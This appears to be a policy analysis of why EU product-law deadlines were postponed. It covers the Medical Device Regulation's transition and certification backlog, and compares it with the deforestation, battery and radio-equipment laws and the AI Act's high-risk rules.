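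The law caused the cancelled launches, because the extensions did not cover new products. The discontinued products are more surprising, since software that was already on sale can generally stay on sale until the end of 2028. The ban on significant changes during the transition may explain them, because an app that cannot change much may soon be obsolete, whereas a surgical instrument can remain the same for ten years.

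Some companies may avoid the medical market. Sixteen of the 35 did not think certification was worthwhile if the buyer was an individual consumer, while at most four said the same about doctors, institutions or insurers. Svempe suggests that developers may therefore offer health apps as wellness products, which need no medical certification. If so, the number of certified apps could fall without the total number of apps falling, and patients could end up using products that nobody had checked.

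### Why the delay favoured products already on sale

The 2023 extension let legacy devices stay on sale for years without the full review that new devices have needed since May 2021. Established manufacturers could keep earning money from their existing devices, while newcomers needed a certificate before they could earn any.

The delays give an advantage to older products rather than to the companies that make them. A large manufacturer with a new pacemaker has to pass the same review as a start-up, but it can pay for the review from sales of its older pacemakers.

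In the Austrian National Public Health Institute's survey, 136 manufacturers had signed an agreement with a notified body for at least some of their devices. The agreements covered only legacy devices for 69 manufacturers, both legacy and new devices for 42, and only new devices for 25. Those 25, about 18%, got no extra time from the extension and had to compete with products that did.

The extension also hurt companies that had complied early. In the same survey, the median cost of a quality-system and a product certificate together was €150,000, and the median cost of maintaining both was €60,000 a year.

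- The first company certifies its existing device at the end of 2023. By the end of 2028 it has spent €150,000 + 5 × €60,000 = €450,000, and its five-year certificates are due for renewal.
- The second keeps selling under its old certificate and obtains the new ones at the end of 2028. It spends €150,000, plus whatever it costs to maintain the old certificate.
- The third has a new device ready at the start of 2023. If it needs nine months to prepare its application and 20 months for the assessment, it cannot sell the device in the EU until mid-2025.

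The first company has spent up to €300,000 more than the second for access to the same market. Under the original deadline, it would have gained customers in May 2024 if the second still had no certificate. The third company would have had the same opportunity a year later. The extension was meant to protect patients from shortages, but it also removed this reward. By late 2025, 22 of the 87 surveyed manufacturers with MDR certificates had already renewed one.

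New companies may also have benefited from the extension. If the old deadline had stood, notified bodies would have been under pressure to process thousands of expiring certificates first. Spreading that work over several years may have shortened the wait for new products. The Austrian institute's figures on waiting times do not separate new devices from old ones, so it is unclear how much this helped.

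Dialysis is an example of what can happen in one field when a stricter law is combined with a long transition. *Medical device regulation and dialysis practice* (Meijers, Shroff and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the equipment available to kidney specialists in Europe. Manufacturers had stopped selling several dialysis machines that once had a significant market share. By September 2025, only a small number of machines had an MDR certificate, while others remained on sale under the old rules. No completely new machine for treatment in dialysis centres had both obtained an MDR certificate and reached a significant market share.

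Suppliers told Meijers and colleagues informally that certification took at least twice the resources it had under the directives, and in some cases more than half of all research and development spending. If that is right, it took up time that engineers might have spent designing new machines. The extension kept the old machines available and let companies spread the certification work over a longer period, but it did not reduce that work.

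The situation is worst for children. No machine on the market is labelled for children under 10 kg, so doctors have to use equipment outside its approved purpose. Meijers and colleagues blame the cost of regulation, which they say discourages manufacturers from making products that sell in small numbers. But they do not show that suitable machines were available before the MDR and then disappeared. The market was always small, and companies might not have made such a machine under the directives either.

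The doctors who wrote this account depend on the equipment and want the law changed. They acknowledge that the MDR's effects are hard to separate from those of high labour costs and rising energy and material prices. Their account is good evidence of what equipment hospitals can buy, but weaker evidence of how much the MDR has affected that supply.

### Growth, patents and launches in the United States

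The device market grew by about 6% a year, according to an industry figure cited by the European Commission, so a general collapse under the MDR is unlikely. The market for laboratory tests grew by 4.3% a year. But market growth is a poor measure of how newcomers fared, because established companies can sell more of their old products to an ageing population. A ten-year average also doesn't show whether growth slowed after 2021.

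Patents measure innovation more directly. Patent applications rose by 19% between 2017 and 2024, or about 2.5% a year, and patents granted rose by 29.5%. Applications to run clinical investigations stayed steady. Companies have evidently kept inventing and testing devices. But a company can patent an invention in Europe and sell it first in the United States, and many patents never lead to a product.

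The Commission reports that companies are increasingly launching devices first in other regions, especially the United States, where they regard approval as faster, more predictable and cheaper for small firms. Its sources are mainly submissions, position papers and a study that surveyed interested parties. In that study, 60% said that the MDR did not encourage companies to introduce highly innovative devices. These are opinions, many from companies with an interest in lighter rules, but they are consistent with the few cases in which companies described their own decisions. Six of the 35 companies Svempe studied were withdrawing a product from the EU while selling it elsewhere, and one manufacturer in the Austrian survey had stopped selling a small number of devices in the EU to concentrate on the American market.

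Some movement of this kind was to be expected, because the MDR reduced the advantage Europe once had from easier approval. Patients lose less when a device reaches Europe two years after the United States than when it never arrives, but the available figures do not separate the two cases.

Certificates are a more direct, though still imperfect, measure of new products. The MDR certificates held by manufacturers in the Austrian survey covered 49,671 devices by October 2025, of which 3,121 (6%) had never carried a CE mark before. The manufacturers described 16 as novel and four as breakthrough devices. The share of new devices was bound to be low while companies were moving their old ranges to the new law. The survey also counted catalogue numbers, so a bone screw in 40 sizes could count as 40 devices. There is no similar count from before 2021, so the figures cannot show a decline in new devices,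 but they do show that most certification work so far has gone into products that patients could already get.

The data on growth, patents and certificates are all consistent with the delay protecting existing sales while new products faced the full cost of complying with the law. But stricter rules alone could have produced the same pattern, so the data don't prove that the delay caused it.

### Mergers and market concentration

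High fixed costs and a long transition could both make a market more concentrated. Small companies might sell their businesses if they cannot afford certification, and large ones can rely on their old products for longer. The Commission did not test this in its evaluation. Its indicators of competitiveness include growth, patents and exports, but not mergers or market shares.

Meijers and colleagues describe a decade of mergers and acquisitions that reduced Europe's role in the dialysis industry. Several large factories closed, and private equity firms bought others. One large company owned by private equity has withdrawn most of its products for long-term dialysis from Western Europe, although it still makes filters in Germany and France. It is unclear how much the MDR contributed, because some of these changes may have begun before it applied, and Meijers and colleagues also cite globalisation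 and rising costs.

They also see a disadvantage for European companies. A manufacturer from outside Europe can certify only the products most likely to succeed in the EU, while a European company has to certify its whole range or lose sales in its home market.

Meanwhile, new suppliers, mainly from China, have entered the European market. Hospitals can choose from more than 300 dialysis filters made by several companies, a range that suits the vast majority of patients. But the choice has narrowed for dialysis machines, which are more complex, and for specialised products such as the charcoal cartridges that doctors use to treat certain poisonings.

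## Did the extra time bring compliance or a revision of the rules?

Legislators moved the Medical Device Regulation's deadlines for existing devices to 2027 and 2028. Almost three years later, in February 2026, notified bodies had issued about 18,000 certificates, six times the total in March 2023. But only slightly more than half of these were first certificates, and notified bodies laid off staff during 2025 because manufacturers sent them too little work. By then the Commission was preparing to rewrite the law, which gave manufacturers a new reason to wait.

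### How far certification has come

The surveys of notified bodies by the Austrian National Public Health Institute give these running totals for the MDR:

| Date | Applications | Certificates | First-time certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 20,704 | 6,978 | 4,542 |
| February 2025 | 28,594 | 12,177 | 7,312 |
| February 2026 | 31,902 | 18,010 | 9,664 |

Certificates other than first-time ones are presumably renewals, or new versions issued after a change, so they bring no more old devices under the MDR. In the year to February 2026, the total number of certificates grew by about 5,800, but the number of first-time certificates grew by only about 2,350. First-time certificates may actually have grown somewhat faster, because a few notified bodies changed how they count in late 2025, which lowered the first-time total.

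The number of applications also needs correcting, since 9,724 of them concerned changes to certificates that manufacturers already held. Subtracting these, the refusals and the first-time certificates leaves

31,902 − 9,724 − 989 − 9,664 = 11,525

applications that may still be open. This is a rough figure. It is too high because manufacturers have withdrawn some applications, and too low because one application can lead to several certificates. It also includes new devices. At the latest pace of about 196 first-time certificates a month, notified bodies would need almost five years to work through these applications, until early 2031. To finish by the end of 2028 they would have to issue about 340 a month.

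Probably well below half of manufacturers have certified their whole range. Team-NB's members alone had about 13,000 medical device clients at the end of 2025. Two months later, all notified bodies together had issued only 6,373 first-time quality system certificates under the MDR. Even if each certificate had gone to a different client of Team-NB's members, about half of those clients would have none. Some clients may not need one, but many that have one will still be waiting for certificates for individual products.

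Makers of laboratory tests started applying later than makers of medical devices, and their applications are still increasing. They filed 1,191 applications under the IVDR in the year to February 2026, up from 838 the year before. Their application deadlines are spread over three years, and the first, in May 2025, caused no rush like the one for medical devices in May 2024. Notified bodies received 269 applications in May and June 2025, compared with 210 in the previous two months. However, this deadline mainly applied to the riskiest tests, which are a small group.

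### Why notified bodies ran out of work

In Team-NB's survey, the total number of certificates under the MDR and IVDR doubled in 2023, doubled again in 2024 and then rose by only 45% in 2025, from 11,292 to 16,453, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*. The change sounds more dramatic than it was. A total that doubles every year requires twice as much work every year, and no certifier can keep that up for long. Team-NB's members issued about 5,665 certificates in 2024 and 5,161 in 2025, a fall of 9%. (Team-NB published two totals for laboratory tests in 2025. With the lower one, the fall is 16%.)

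The drop in new work was larger, with MDR applications to Team-NB's members falling from 6,396 in 2024 to about 5,000 in 2025. Team-NB told Eglovitch's publication that notified bodies were "forced to lay off staff", that submissions were still falling, and that it expected this to continue until the vote on the revision of the law. It warned that some bodies might have to close.

Part of the fall was inevitable. Manufacturers of old devices had to apply by May 2024 to keep the extension, so few of them had reason to apply in 2025. Some companies also have fewer products to certify. Eglovitch cites a study by the consultancy EY for the Commission, in which more than half of device companies in the EU had reduced their product ranges.

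Neither reason explains why notified bodies had too little to do while thousands of applications were open. Manufacturers had to sign their agreements by September 2024. About half of notified bodies now take 13 to 18 months on average to assess a quality system and a product together after an agreement is signed, and another third take 19 to 24 months. Most of the files should therefore have been finished between late 2025 and the autumn of 2026, and the assessors should have been very busy in 2025. The most likely explanation is that manufacturers had not yet sent the remaining documents or answered questions for many of the files.

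Some of these manufacturers were probably struggling to comply rather than deliberately waiting. Team-NB stated that 65% of MDR files lack at least half of the required information, although its chart seems to count notified bodies rather than files. The figure was 80% in 2022 and 75% in 2024, so applications are slowly improving.

But waiting also made financial sense. A manufacturer with a signed agreement can sell its old device until the end of 2027 or 2028 whether it finishes the assessment early or late. In 2022 companies could only hope for a later deadline, but since December 2025 they have also been able to hope for an easier law. If the revision moves a product to a lower risk class, a manufacturer that certifies it now will have paid for a review it did not need. Team-NB's forecast fits this explanation, but its members depend on certification fees and want the uncertainty to end,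 so they are not neutral.

Makers of class III devices, such as hip implants, have little time left to wait. A company whose assessment takes 13 to 24 months must have its documents ready between the end of 2025 and November 2026 to finish before the end of 2027.

Notified bodies could still meet the final date in principle. If all of the roughly 5,800 certificates they issue in a year went to open first-time applications, they would clear those applications in about two years, in early 2028. That is slightly too late for the riskiest devices but early enough for the rest. In practice, they also have to handle changes and renewals. Team-NB says training an assessor takes 12 to 18 months, so the bodies cannot quickly replace the people who left in 2025. If manufacturers complete their files only in 2027, they may face a shortage like the one in 2022, and legislators may face the same request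 for more time. Without a change in the law or much faster submissions, some devices will almost certainly miss the dates.

### What the Commission proposed

Pressure to change the substance of the law had been growing since at least 2024. On 23 October 2024, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose the most urgent changes by the end of March 2025. It wanted them made through delegated and implementing acts, which the Commission can adopt without reopening the regulation. Medtech Insight's *EU Regulatory Round-Up* attributes Parliament's change of position to lobbying by the device industry.

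The Commission took longer and went further, proposing a regulation on 16 December 2025, COM(2025) 1023, that would amend both the MDR and the IVDR. It relied on its evaluation of the two laws. *Medical devices simplifying the rules* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026) summarises the evaluation as having found unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks, uncertainty for companies and delays for patients.

Trevino, in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, lists the end of the fixed five-year certificate among the main changes. Today a manufacturer has to renew every certificate after at most five years, even if neither the device nor the evidence about it has changed. Renewing the 9,664 first-time certificates would mean about 1,900 renewals a year, equal to a third of everything notified bodies issued in the year to February 2026. Ending fixed expiry dates would let assessors spend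 that time on devices they have never reviewed, and would prevent the recurring waves of work that specialists predicted when legislators set common deadlines in 2023. But more would depend on the checks that notified bodies make while a certificate is running, because the manufacturer would no longer have to prove its case again by a set date.

The proposal would also put some devices into lower risk classes. This matters most for products that drop into class I, which manufacturers can usually assess themselves. Fewer devices would then need certificates, which could do more to help manufacturers meet the 2028 deadline than any increase in the speed of assessment.

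The Commission wants separate routes to the market for breakthrough devices and orphan devices. Unlike the 2023 extension, such a route could lower the cost of certifying a product with very few sales.

Notified bodies would have to complete assessments within set times, according to EPR's *European Commission proposes a Regulation to simplify rules*. This would make planning easier, but the effect may be modest because manufacturers account for about half of the time an assessment takes, and a limit on the notified body does not make them answer faster. A strict limit could also lead notified bodies to refuse more incomplete files, which they have rarely done so far. The proposal would also have the European Medicines Agency, which until now has mainly dealt with medicines, coordinate more of the system, monitor shortages and give companies scientific and regulatory advice. A list of critical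 devices, which legislators did not have when they extended the deadlines in 2023, would show which products patients cannot do without.

The proposal would also change how the AI Act applies to medical devices.

The main changes that Trevino and EPR describe do not include another general extension of the transition. The 2027 and 2028 dates remain binding until a new law takes effect.

### The state of the negotiations

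The proposal was well received at first. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, trade unions and other groups, welcomed it in April 2026 by 191 votes to none, with four abstentions, in an opinion that the Council of the European Union circulated. EPR's *Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU Presents Progress Report* (2026) says that in June the member states supported simplification and more uniform practice among notified bodies, though Agence Europe's *Medical devices* adds that they wanted adjustments.

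Parliament's public health committee kept most of the proposal but made some changes, RAPS reported in *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The Cypriot news site Sigmalive reported in *Συμβούλιο Υγείας ΕΕ* (2026) that the health ministers adopted the Council's negotiating position on 8 December 2026. At that meeting, Cyprus's health minister, Neophytos Charalambides, argued that simpler procedures would help keep safety standards high and devices available.

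Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that Parliament would vote in December, which may have meant a vote in committee or in plenary. Once the plenary has settled its position, Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a common text. Even a quick agreement in 2027 would leave makers of class III devices only months before their deadline. Meanwhile, they cannot safely plan on rules that do not exist yet or be sure that the current ones will still apply when their assessment ends.

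### Repair or retreat

Industry and many clinicians think the revision fixes a law whose requirements are too strict. MedTech Europe broadly supports the changes for laboratory tests and wants some to go further, according to RAPS's *Euro Roundup*. In its position paper, EANM (2026), the European Association of Nuclear Medicine says the MDR has improved safety and trust through stronger clinical evaluation and monitoring, but that certification is too complex, slow and expensive, especially for software and for devices that hospitals develop themselves.

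The association also asks for more capacity at notified bodies, although these were dismissing assessors at the time. Both complaints can be justified, because a body with idle staff for ordinary instruments may have nobody who understands imaging software. The association does not want lighter rules everywhere. Doctors place tiny radioactive spheres in the body to irradiate a tumour from within. The law treats these spheres as devices, so some of the safety monitoring that applies to medicines does not cover them, and the association wants legislators to look at this more closely.

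TÜV-Verband, Germany's association of technical inspection companies, some of which are notified bodies, sees the revision very differently. In *Medizinprodukte*, it accused the Commission of giving up the precautionary principle by largely abolishing unannounced audits and reducing other checks. It repeated its objection to fewer independent checks when commenting on the health committee's version. In December 2026 it welcomed some progress in the Council's position but still warned of safety gaps. It suggested fewer checks and lower costs as a reward for manufacturers with a proven record of quality, and the normal checks for everyone else.

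The inspection companies would lose income from fewer audits, which is a reason to examine their argument carefully but not to dismiss it. Their argument is strong on unannounced audits, because a surprise visit is one of the few checks that might have exposed the PIP fraud, and changes to certificates or clinical evidence do not replace it. Team-NB's members withdrew 1,090 certificates in 2025 and gave unsatisfactory unannounced audits as one of the reasons. Team-NB does not break the total down by reason, so these audits may have led to only a few withdrawals, but even a rare discovery can matter a lot if it stops another fraud like PIP.

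Rewarding a good record is attractive because it would direct checks to where problems are most likely. But new companies have no record, so they would face the full burden while established manufacturers got relief. The long transition has already favoured products that were on sale before 2021.

Patients have reasons to support both sides. A special route for orphan devices would address some of the complaints that patient organisations made during the Commission's evaluation. But patients who need an ordinary implant with many certified versions gain little from fewer audits and bear the risk if a manufacturer cheats.

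Whether the delay gave legislators time to learn or companies time to weaken the law depends on the part of the revision. If legislators learned from experience, their changes should address faults that someone has measured. The time limits, the more uniform practice among notified bodies, the list of critical devices and the route for orphan devices do this fairly well. The problems they address became apparent only when companies and authorities tried to apply the MDR. Keeping the original date might have revealed them sooner, but with more harm to patients.

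If the delay mainly gave companies time to press for weaker rules, we would expect the changes to target the requirements that companies call expensive, with little evidence that those requirements were useless. The cuts to unannounced audits fit this pattern, as do lower risk classes unless incident data support them. Most devices on the market in 2025 had not yet been reviewed under the MDR, so legislators are about to relax some requirements before anyone knows what they achieve. Supporters of the revision can answer that the costs are already known, and that waiting for safety data would drive more products with small sales off the market. That is a good argument for helping orphan devices, but it gives little reason to inspect large manufacturers less often.

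The two explanations also imply different outcomes in 2027. If manufacturers have only been waiting to learn which rules will apply, they should complete their files soon after legislators adopt the revision, as Team-NB expects. If the earlier extensions have taught them that waiting benefits them, submissions will stay low and companies will ask for another postponement as the deadline for class III devices approaches. Another extension would again penalise the companies that certified early, because they paid for a stricter review than their slower competitors may need.

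## Have other EU product rules been delayed for the same reasons?

Between 2023 and 2025 the EU also postponed its cybersecurity rules for radio equipment, its law against deforestation and the supply-chain duties in its battery law. Only the battery duties shared the MDR's shortage of notified bodies. The radio rules lacked standards, and the Commission feared that the deforestation law's computer system would fail under the load.

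### A year for late standards

In October 2021 the Commission added cybersecurity requirements under the Radio Equipment Directive for connected devices such as phones, smartwatches and baby monitors. The devices must not harm networks and must protect users' personal data and guard against fraud. The rules were to apply from 1 August 2024.

The Commission waited until August 2022 to request the matching harmonised standards and wanted them by 30 September 2023, which would have given manufacturers ten months to redesign and test their products. But the standards bodies had never written harmonised standards on these subjects and asked for at least nine more months. The standards would then have been ready at the end of June 2024 at the earliest, about a month before the rules were due to apply. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2444* (2023) therefore moved the application date to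 1 August 2025, without conditions.

Standards are voluntary, but the Commission wrote that their absence made compliance "very cumbersome". A manufacturer that does not follow one must have a notified body, an outside assessor, check its product against these requirements. Late standards could therefore have sent thousands of ordinary devices for assessment at once, causing a shortage of assessors.

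Companies learned of the change early, because the Commission adopted it a year before the old date and published it nine months before. The Commission could move quickly because it was amending its own act. Parliament and the Council can block such a change but do not negotiate it line by line.

In January 2025 the Commission cited the new standards, the EN 18031 series, in the Official Journal, with some restrictions. Manufacturers had six months to use them, less than originally planned, but the requirements still took effect on the new date, 1 August 2025, according to the Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2025). It is less certain how many products comply, since manufacturers that follow the standards can assess their own products. The institute was already reporting the repeal of these rules, because a broader law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers the same risks.

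### Two postponements of the deforestation law

The Deforestation Regulation of 2023 covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soy and wood, along with many products made from them. Companies may sell these in the EU only if they come from land that has not been deforested since the end of 2020 and were produced in line with local law. Companies show this by filing a due diligence statement, normally with the land's coordinates, in an information system run by the Commission. The law involves no CE mark, notified bodies or harmonised standards, so it is a useful check on whether deadlines slip without them.

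The main duties were to apply from 30 December 2024. In *Regulation (EU) 2024/3234* (2024), the European Parliament and Council postponed them unconditionally to 30 December 2025 so that non-EU countries, member states and companies could be "fully prepared". The Commission was also running late. It launched the information system on 4 December 2024, leaving only 26 days to file statements before the original date, and had published its guidance document in the Official Journal only three weeks before the launch.

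The extra year did not solve the problem. During 2025 the Commission sharply raised its forecast of the system's traffic, and in October it proposed changes to avoid a failure. Under the 2023 law, every large company in a supply chain had to file its own statement. A coffee shipment that passed through four large companies, such as an importer, a roaster, a wholesaler and a supermarket chain, required at least four statements.

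*Regulation (EU) 2025/2650* (European Parliament and Council, 2025) left this duty with the first company to place the product on the EU market, here the importer. It also let small farmers and foresters in low-risk countries file a single simplified declaration, and it postponed the law by another year. Larger companies now have until 30 December 2026 to comply, and most small ones have until 30 June 2027.

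The overloaded system explains why legislators wanted fewer statements, but it doesn't explain everything they did. In its October proposal, the Commission kept the December 2025 date for larger companies, with a six-month grace period before enforcement. Parliament and the Council gave everyone the full year. Several member states and industry groups had asked for a delay because of red tape, according to European Newsroom's *EU deforestation law faces fresh setback as businesses warn of economic fallout*. Parliament backed the delay by 402 votes to 250, with support from centre-right and far-right groups. Legislators also removed printed products from the law and ordered another review of the burden on companies within about four months.

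Both postponements appeared in the Official Journal a week before the rules were due to apply, when any company that had prepared on time had already spent the money. A large roaster that had built software for its own statements in 2025 no longer needed to file them. Device manufacturers that certified early had a similar loss.

The European Commission's *Simplification review on the Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2026), published in May, estimated that all the changes together would cut companies' yearly compliance costs by about 75%, and proposed no further amendment of the basic law. The Commission had closed the information system to rebuild it for the new duties. In January 2026, more than a year after the system's launch, it surveyed 140 companies to find out how much data the system would have to handle. The system was accessible again from June, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels adopts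 implementation measures for EU's Deforestation Regulation* (2026). In July the Commission moved to take leather and some other products out of the law and to add others, such as soluble coffee, from the end of 2027.

This time the Commission has resisted another delay. The law firm Hogan Lovells noted in May that the Commission had ruled one out, and Euronews reported in *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026) that, as of the end of October, the rules were still due to apply on 30 December. However, the Commission has proposed a further exemption, for French Guiana, through a special procedure that avoids reopening the whole law, according to Euractiv's *Bruxelles demande une dérogation à la loi sur la déforestation*.

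The Commission estimates that the law will prevent 208,000 hectares of deforestation a year. If it had worked fully from the first day, the two-year delay would have allowed about 416,000 hectares of deforestation. The real loss is probably smaller, because the law had effects before it applied. The review cites a count by the organisation Forest Trends, which found more than 60 government initiatives linked to the law across at least 25 producer countries by February 2026. Ghana, for example, has mapped thousands of cocoa farms and connected their records to export data. A postponed deadline can still lead people to prepare if they believe it will eventually arrive.

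### Batteries without verifiers

The Batteries Regulation repeats the MDR's problem most closely. It requires larger battery companies to check their cobalt, natural graphite, lithium and nickel supply chains for environmental and social harm, such as child labour in mines. A notified body must verify each company's policy for these checks. Legislators adopted the law in July 2023, four months after extending the MDR's transition because there were too few notified bodies. They again set a date about two years away for duties that depended on newly designated notified bodies.

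By July 2025, a month before the duties were due to apply, only about half of the member states had named the authority that would assess and supervise these verifiers, according to the compliance blog IGARR in *EU* (2025). A Council statement that PubAffairs Bruxelles reprinted in *Simplification* gives a further reason, that nobody had settled which standard to use for accreditation, the step in which a national body confirms that a verifier is competent. The European Parliament and Council moved the duties from 18 August 2025 to 18 August 2027 in *Regulation (EU) 2025/1561* (2025). They cited the slow designation of notified bodies, industry checking schemes that the Commission had not yet recognised, and the time companies needed to adjust their supply chains as geopolitics shifted.

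The Commission had also missed its 18 February 2025 deadline for guidelines, and legislators moved the deadline to 26 July 2026. They lengthened the time companies have between the guidelines and the duties from six months to almost 13.

Neither companies nor member states had to meet any condition to benefit from the two extra years, although member states were responsible for much of the delay. The act sets no date by which each member state must have a working authority.

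The first notified body under the law appeared in February 2026, almost six months after the original date. It was a Hungarian subsidiary of the testing company TÜV Rheinland, according to SMM's *TÜV Rheinland Officially Approved as a Notified Body* (2026). Later that month, TÜV SÜD's Danish company obtained accreditation but still had to seek recognition as a notified body, CDX reported in *Regulatory News* (2026). This progress is modest, because a body that can test a battery's safety and performance is not necessarily authorised to verify where its cobalt came from. TÜV Rheinland still gives August 2027 as the start of the supply-chain duties.

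### A date that held and one still to come

In 2022 legislators amended the Radio Equipment Directive to require phones, tablets and other small devices to charge through a USB-C port from 28 December 2024, and the requirement took effect on schedule.

Unlike the cybersecurity rules, the charger rule could rely on an existing technical specification, which legislators could write into the law instead of asking a standards body to develop one. Many manufacturers already used the port, and Apple switched its new iPhones to it in September 2023. An inspector can also check compliance by looking at the device, whereas checking whether a baby monitor protects personal data takes far more work. The comparison suggests that a fixed date is much safer when the technical solution exists before the law, though it does not mean that legislators should regulate only what industry already does.

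The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 will be a harder test of whether deadlines hold. It sets cybersecurity requirements for most hardware and software that connects to other devices or networks. Legislators set the deadline for the main obligations at 11 December 2027, three years after the act entered into force, so it is too early to know whether they will postpone it. They set earlier dates for the rules on designating notified bodies (11 June 2026) and for manufacturers' duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting (11 September 2026).

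This calendar separates duties that companies can meet with their own staff from those that depend on standards or assessors. Most manufacturers covered by the act can also assess their own products. The schedule looks tight for the rest, because it leaves 548 days between the start of designation and the main date, about half the average time designation took under the MDR. The procedure is lighter here because it has no joint European inspection team, but national authorities were late under the battery law without one.

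### Causes and outcomes compared

The table sorts the postponements by cause, using the reasons legislators gave and the evidence of what was missing at the time. It includes the MDR's 2023 extension for comparison.

| Postponement | Assessors | Standards | Public systems and guidance | Company readiness | Political change | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio equipment, 2023 | – | Main cause | – | – | – | Rules applied at the new date |
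| Deforestation, 2024 | – | – | Contributed | Main stated cause | Unclear | Postponed again |
| Deforestation, 2025 | – | – | Main stated cause | Contributed | Contributed | Duties cut back; due 30 December 2026 |
| Batteries, 2025 | Main cause | Contributed | Contributed | Contributed | Contributed | Open until 18 August 2027 |
| MDR, 2023 | Main cause | – | Contributed | Main cause | – | Open until 2027 and 2028; legislators are revising the law |

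Only two of these new dates have arrived. The radio rules began to apply on their new date, but legislators postponed the deforestation law again. For the radio rules, the Commission knew exactly what was missing and based the new date on when it expected that to be ready. When legislators first delayed the deforestation law, they gave everyone another year to prepare without identifying a specific task to be finished by then. That difference may explain the outcomes, but so may others, such as the radio rules affecting fewer companies and meeting much less political opposition.

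The causes in the table also deserve some suspicion, because legislators write the official reasons for a postponement to justify a decision they have already made. An overloaded computer system is easier to defend as a reason than objections from industry. The cases are not independent either. The battery delay was part of a wider package to simplify EU law, and legislators justified the second deforestation delay partly with a 2024 report on European competitiveness. *Regulation 2025/2439* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) deferred chemical labelling rules so that companies could prepare for changes that the Commission had proposed. These three delays, all in 2025, may therefore reflect a change in political mood more than three separate failures to prepare.

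A bigger problem is that this section covers these laws because legislators postponed them. As an invented example, suppose 30 of 50 product laws lacked a standard, an assessor or a public system a year before their application dates, and legislators postponed four of those 30 and none of the other 20. Someone who studied only the four would find poor preparation every time and might conclude that it always leads to delay, even though the other 26 unprepared laws applied on schedule.

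This is a real possibility, since the MDR itself began to apply in May 2021 despite its shortage of notified bodies and standards.

These few cases are enough to show that a missing standard, assessor or public system can delay an EU product law, and that this happens outside medical devices too. They cannot show how likely a delay is when one of these is missing, or which gap matters most. To estimate either, researchers would have to take every EU product law from a given period, including those that applied on time, and record what was ready a year before each law was due to apply.

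## Why were the AI Act's high-risk rules postponed?

In mid-June 2026, less than seven weeks before the AI Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply, companies had no harmonised standard to follow. The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft, and member states were late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Legislators gave these gaps as their reason for moving the dates. The delay also suited companies and governments that wanted lighter digital rules for other reasons.

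### From proposal to law in eight months

As adopted in 2024, the AI Act was to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 and to product-embedded ones from 2 August 2027. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing both dates in COM(2025) 836, part of a package to simplify EU digital law. The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026. Five days later, two European Parliament committees backed a joint report by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of the Parliament (Niestadt, 2026).

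Negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Omnibus on 7 May. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems were originally due to apply. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that the Omnibus was the first formal amendment of the AI Act.

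Legislators were under pressure to adopt the postponement by 2 August. Otherwise the rules would have applied as originally scheduled, and companies counting on the delay would have been in breach of the law. Rejecting the postponement therefore became harder with every month after November.

Stand-alone systems gained 16 months and product-embedded ones 12, so the gap between their deadlines shrank from a year to eight months. The recitals contain no calculation for either extension.

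### A start date that depended on readiness

The European Commission originally proposed that the high-risk rules start once companies had enough support to comply. This support could include harmonised standards, guidelines or common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself when standards are missing. The Commission would have confirmed by formal decision that enough support was available, and the rules would have applied six months later to stand-alone systems and 12 months later to product-embedded ones. If the decision came late or never, the rules would still have applied from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

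For stand-alone systems, the start date would have been the earlier of these two:

- the Commission's decision plus six months
- 2 December 2027

With a decision on 1 March 2027, for example, the rules would have applied from 1 September 2027. A decision after 2 June 2027 would have made no difference, because the latest possible start date would have come first. The mechanism could therefore only make the rules apply earlier than the latest dates. By dropping it and keeping those dates, Parliament and the Council chose the longest delay the Commission had proposed.

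Business groups disagreed about how to set the new dates. Niestadt reports that SME United, which represents small firms, thought the dates had to be linked to standards and official guidance. The telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA wanted even more time, a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, preferred fixed dates and suggested the two that legislators adopted. Both dates were already in the Commission's proposal as the latest possible ones, so their adoption is not evidence that legislators followed CCIA Europe.

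The main objection was uncertainty. SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025), published two days after the proposal, warned that the unclear timing could make matters more complex instead of simpler. Under the mechanism, a company selling recruitment software might have learned its deadline only six months in advance. According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the EU's data protection authorities accepted that a change in timing might be justified but cautioned against making core safeguards depend too heavily on when standards arrived.

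Legislators most likely preferred fixed dates because they are predictable, though the AI Omnibus does not state a reason. Fixed dates also removed a Commission decision that companies could have lobbied to delay. But they prevent the rules from starting early if the standards are finished sooner than expected. In a recital, the European Parliament and Council tell the Commission to have the supporting measures ready "in due time" to avoid further delays, but the dates stay the same even if the measures are late.

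### Two missed deadlines for standards

In May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act was published, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standardisation organisations, to deliver standards by April 2025. That schedule would have given companies about 15 months to work with the finished standards. CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline. In June 2025 the Commission updated the request and gave them until August 2025, but they missed that date too, according to the European Parliament's research service.

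Because the request came early, the experts had to start working out how to put the text into practice while legislators were still negotiating it. The subject was also difficult, because a standard on human oversight has to work both for software that ranks job applicants and for software that helps run a power grid.

A European standard normally goes through an enquiry, in which national members comment on the draft, and then a formal vote. To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC made an exception in October 2025 that let AI standards skip the vote if the enquiry went well (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The experts would deal with any comments in the next version, which they would start immediately after publication. This saves time, but companies may have to adapt to a revised standard soon after adopting the original.

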